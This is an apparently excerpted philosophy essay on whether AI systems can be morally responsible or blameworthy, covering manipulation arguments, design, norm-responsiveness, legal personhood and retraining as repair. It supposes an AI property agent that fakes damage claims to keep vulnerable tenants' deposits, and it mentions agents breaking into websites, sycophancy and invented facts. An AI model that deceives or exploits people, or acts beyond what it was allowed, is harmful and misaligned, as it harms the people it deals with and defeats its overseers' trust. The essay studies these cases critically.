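Hakli and Mäkelä introduce their argument with Beth, whose values the brainwashers erased. Sweet Sally, who woke up with a killer's values, is the same sort of victim. But a new robot has no earlier values to erase. A language model picks up many tendencies in pretraining, but at that stage it will continue a saint's letter or a swindler's equally well, so it hardly has values of its own to lose.

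Ernie is a closer match, because Diana took nothing from him. But she planned what he would do, whereas developers foresee few of a model's particular acts and don't want many of the harmful ones. People are most tempted to excuse Mele's characters when someone has taken away their better values or planned their crimes, and neither is true of a trained model.

The argument therefore needs the comparison with Ernie, and it needs Ernie to be excused even without Diana's foresight. Mele describes a suitable case, which Hakli and Mäkelä quote. A devil creates an agent with certain values that the agent can't get rid of. Like Diana, the devil doesn't bypass any capacities, but Mele still thinks the values are compelled.

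This fits a robot much better than Beth's story does, but it less obviously excuses anyone. According to Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Mele himself expects compatibilists to regard Ernie as free and responsible. Fischer says the same about Plum when neuroscientists program him at the beginning of his life, because the programming doesn't override anything.

Some AI systems may still resemble Sally. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse to help with fraud, and a criminal retrains a copy until it complies. If the model had values, the criminal erased some of them. The retrained copy would then have an excuse that the original lacked.

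### Companies and loosely designed machines

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) compares machine designers with people who secretly manipulate others. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and stands ready to stop Y from sparing Z. If Y empties Z's bank account, Y may still be to blame, because Y may have wanted to do it anyway. But if X tampers with Y's mind so that Y can't even conceive of leaving Z alone, Courtenage thinks Y is not to blame. He thinks designers do to machines what X does to Y in this second case.

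Building in some randomness wouldn't free the machine, because its designers would have decided that it should act on the random results. Letting it rewrite its own code wouldn't free it either, since the original design would determine which changes it made. People also design companies for a purpose, but the directors can change a company's aims based on their own beliefs. Courtenage concludes that companies can be responsible and machines, at least for now, can't.

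Courtenage allows one possible exception. Designers might give a robot only a very general goal, such as making people happy by being happy itself, and leave it to find out how. A design this loose might leave the robot free enough to be responsible, though he doesn't say how loose it must be. Language models are hard to place because "be helpful and honest" is about as general as "make people happy", but developers also reward models for how they handle many particular tasks.

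This exception needn't favour careless companies, even if they can blame the machine more when they specify less. Blaming a machine needn't reduce the blame its makers deserve for releasing it recklessly, just as blaming the hypnotised landlord doesn't excuse his partner.

### What a designer would have to do

In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. But some theories make the designer's task much harder than others. The positions he describes in his thesis suggest why:

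- Frankfurt and Watson consider only what an agent is like now. A designer has to give it the right capacities and the right relation between its desires and its actions. The cost is that brainwashed Beth is responsible too.
- Fischer and Mele excuse Beth but not Ernie. A designer can create a responsible agent, but presumably mustn't override its values later.
- Other philosophers think that people lose responsibility when another agent is the main source of what they do. A designer then has to avoid being that source.

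Gudmunsen defended a view of this last kind in his thesis, where he was stricter about machines. He took the idea of an action's causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. The source is roughly whatever the action most reliably depends on. If you go home, the source is normally your decision, since in many circumstances you would have stayed if you had decided to. Gudmunsen held that an agent isn't responsible for an action whose source is something *another* agent did. On this view, evolution and chance don't excuse anybody, so he accepts that Beth would be responsible if an electrical field had changed her values by accident.

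Gudmunsen concluded that no existing AI system is responsible, and that the best hope of making one was to let artificial agents evolve. He argued that a system's behaviour depends most reliably on its designers, who would have built it differently if they had wanted something else or if conditions had been different. This is plausible when a system does what its designers wanted, but much less so when an agent breaks into a website that its makers never had in mind. They were aiming at different behaviour, and a slightly different task might have prevented the break-in. So by Gudmunsen's test, a machine may have the weakest excuse for behaviour that nobody wanted.

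### Is anything forbidden to a machine?

Hakli and Mäkelä only supposed that robots had the capacities of a moral agent. If today's systems lack those capacities, the systems' history hardly matters. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a responsible agent must own its commitments, whereas a language model only turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities, and that the randomness in its word selection doesn't amount to choice.

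Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, goes further and argues that systems of this kind could never respond to norms, however capable they became:

1. A system responds to norms only if it treats some things as forbidden and not merely costly, and can stop when it is about to do one of them.
2. Training on human ratings turns everything people value into a single score.
3. A system that maximises a single score will give up any value for enough of another. It never stops, but moves on to the output with the next-highest score.
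4. So no such system can respond to norms.

If accuracy adds 100 points to a system's score and pleasing the user adds 101, the system will sacrifice accuracy. Sarma contrasts an autopilot with a human pilot in a storm when the instruments contradict each other. The autopilot goes on calculating, while the pilot stops because carrying on would be wrong. In Sarma's view, training a model to refuse harmful requests only adds a penalty for complying, which is why people can still persuade it to comply.

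The third step seems to confuse how developers train a system with how it works afterwards. Natural selection also favours whatever scores best on one measure, reproductive success, and it produced people who wouldn't sell their children at any price. Sarma replies that optimisation doesn't wholly determine how human minds work. That is probably true, but it means optimisation can produce a mind that does more than optimise.

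The first step is also doubtful. A strict consequentialist weighs every value against every other and would break any promise for a large enough benefit, but we can still blame him if he gives his tenants' interests no weight.

Sarma cites models' flattery and invented facts as evidence that they lack the capacity to stop. But people also flatter their bosses and make things up, and Sarma counts this as a failure to use a capacity they have. We need an independent reason to treat models' lapses differently.

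*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more modest evidence. Models sometimes fail to notice that a situation violates human values, the values they express can change with the wording of a question, and their moral judgements may be inconsistent across cases. These findings concern particular systems, and later systems may do better, but the findings give a better reason to doubt that present models are moral agents than an argument about everything training could produce does.

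Sarma also concludes that there is no responsibility gap, because a machine can't bear responsibility and so all of it falls on designers, companies and users. But Matthias was worried that *people* might lack the control that responsibility requires, so showing that the machine isn't to blame doesn't show that somebody else is.

### Arresting the ship

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, try to avoid such disputes in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that communities give to things for practical purposes. A community can grant or impose these separately, so it could make an AI system liable to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

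Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is nobody to sue. Maritime courts have long faced a similar problem, because shipowners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software, provided the agent has a stable identity, such as one recorded in a register.

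Arresting the ship might get victims their money whether or not the ship is blameworthy, and nobody has to resent the ship. Leibo and colleagues would ask what practical difference blameworthiness makes. It matters to a victim who wants to know whether someone treated her with contempt or whether what happened to her was more like a storm.

A bioethicist reports in an Undark essay (2026) that critics of AI personhood fear it would shift responsibility away from human beings. Waltermann, a legal scholar at Maastricht, rejects the argument that AI systems shouldn't be legally responsible because other agents could hide behind them. The psychological evidence is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes an experiment based on real AI failures. When a story included a moral violation, participants thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but they didn't think worse of the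 company, the programmers or the users. In another study, people held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, and expected developers to pay more.

### When a machine keeps the deposits

Suppose the landlord retires and has an AI agent manage his flats. Its developer trained it to increase income, and nobody told it to cheat, but it invents damage and keeps tenants' deposits. It targets tenants who can't afford lawyers. If asked, it accurately describes what losing the money means to them.

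Talbert thinks Ann can resent the brainwashed Beth, so he wouldn't excuse the agent just because others gave it its aims. He would ask whether its conduct expresses a judgement that the tenants don't matter. If it only tracks sums of money, it is like Psychlops, which is too simple to be malicious. If it uses what it has learned about the tenants' lives to exploit them, that looks more like contempt.

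The accurate answers are some evidence of this, but the agent may only have learned what people say about losing money. Nelkin would require it to understand what it was disregarding. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) mentions a recent sceptic who draws on Strawson's reactive attitudes to argue that language models can't be accountable, because they aren't moral agents. On Scanlon's account, the tenants can blame the agent only if it has an attitude towards them. They may stop trusting it in any case, but that need not be blame, since people also stop trusting a faulty smoke alarm.

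On Williams's view, the agent's reasons depend on its own motivations. If it is motivated only by income, it is another hard case, and if it has no motivations at all, it has no reasons. But suppose the developer also trained it to be honest, and it disavows cheating, as the models that METR tested did. If the disavowal reflects a real motivation, the agent had an internal reason to be honest and didn't act on it. A subjectivist who thinks blame requires reasons could then blame the machine more easily than the landlord.

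Addressing blame to a wrongdoer makes most sense if he might come to see our point. A tenant who complains to the agent may get an apology and her money back within seconds. But models trained on human ratings tend to agree with users who say false things, according to research that Sarma cites. If the agent would apologise just as readily to a tenant who really had wrecked the kitchen, it hasn't recognised anything about the first tenant's complaint. An agent would be a more suitable target for blame if it argued back when a complaint was unfair, as Fricker's accused friend did, and treated the next tenant better when the complaint was fair.

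If blame is a practice, as Ng suggests, people already seem to include machines in it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* reports an experiment in which participants blamed a human being, a group and a robot to a similar degree. But people also get angry at printers, and this doesn't make printers blameworthy. An expressivist has to decide whether to accept norms on which anger at the agent is fitting. An error theorist thinks that neither the agent nor the landlord is blameworthy.

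### Blame or repair?

Suppose the developer hears about the deposits and retrains the agent, lowering its score whenever it keeps one unfairly. This is repair, though it may look like punishment and the agent may also be blameworthy. The developer would do the same to a copy that had never dealt with a tenant, if tests showed that the copy was going to cheat, and nobody could blame the copy for taking deposits it hadn't taken. So the developer is trying to prevent future cheating, and takes what Strawson called the objective attitude towards the agent.

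Courtenage suggests that a boycott translates customers' anger into a form that a company can respond to, even though the company isn't conscious. Perhaps retraining could do the same for a machine. But a boycott leaves the directors to work out what they did wrong and what to change. Retraining is more like Bagley's bump on the head, because the developer adjusts the model's numbers and leaves it nothing to work out.

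Some ways of correcting an agent come closer to blame. A tenant or an engineer could tell it what was wrong with keeping the deposits and leave it to change its own plans. Parents do something similar when they tell a small child that she was unkind, before she fully understands the word. If the agent then acted differently because of the explanation, including in situations nobody had mentioned, the tenant or engineer would have given it a reason and not merely a new habit.

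If the agent already had values of its own, retraining might do to it what the psychologists did to Sally, though for a better reason. It might also make less sense to blame the retrained agent for what it did before, since it would no longer have the attitude that the tenants resented. The tenants would still be without their deposits, and could ask the owner and the developer why nobody had checked what the agent was doing.
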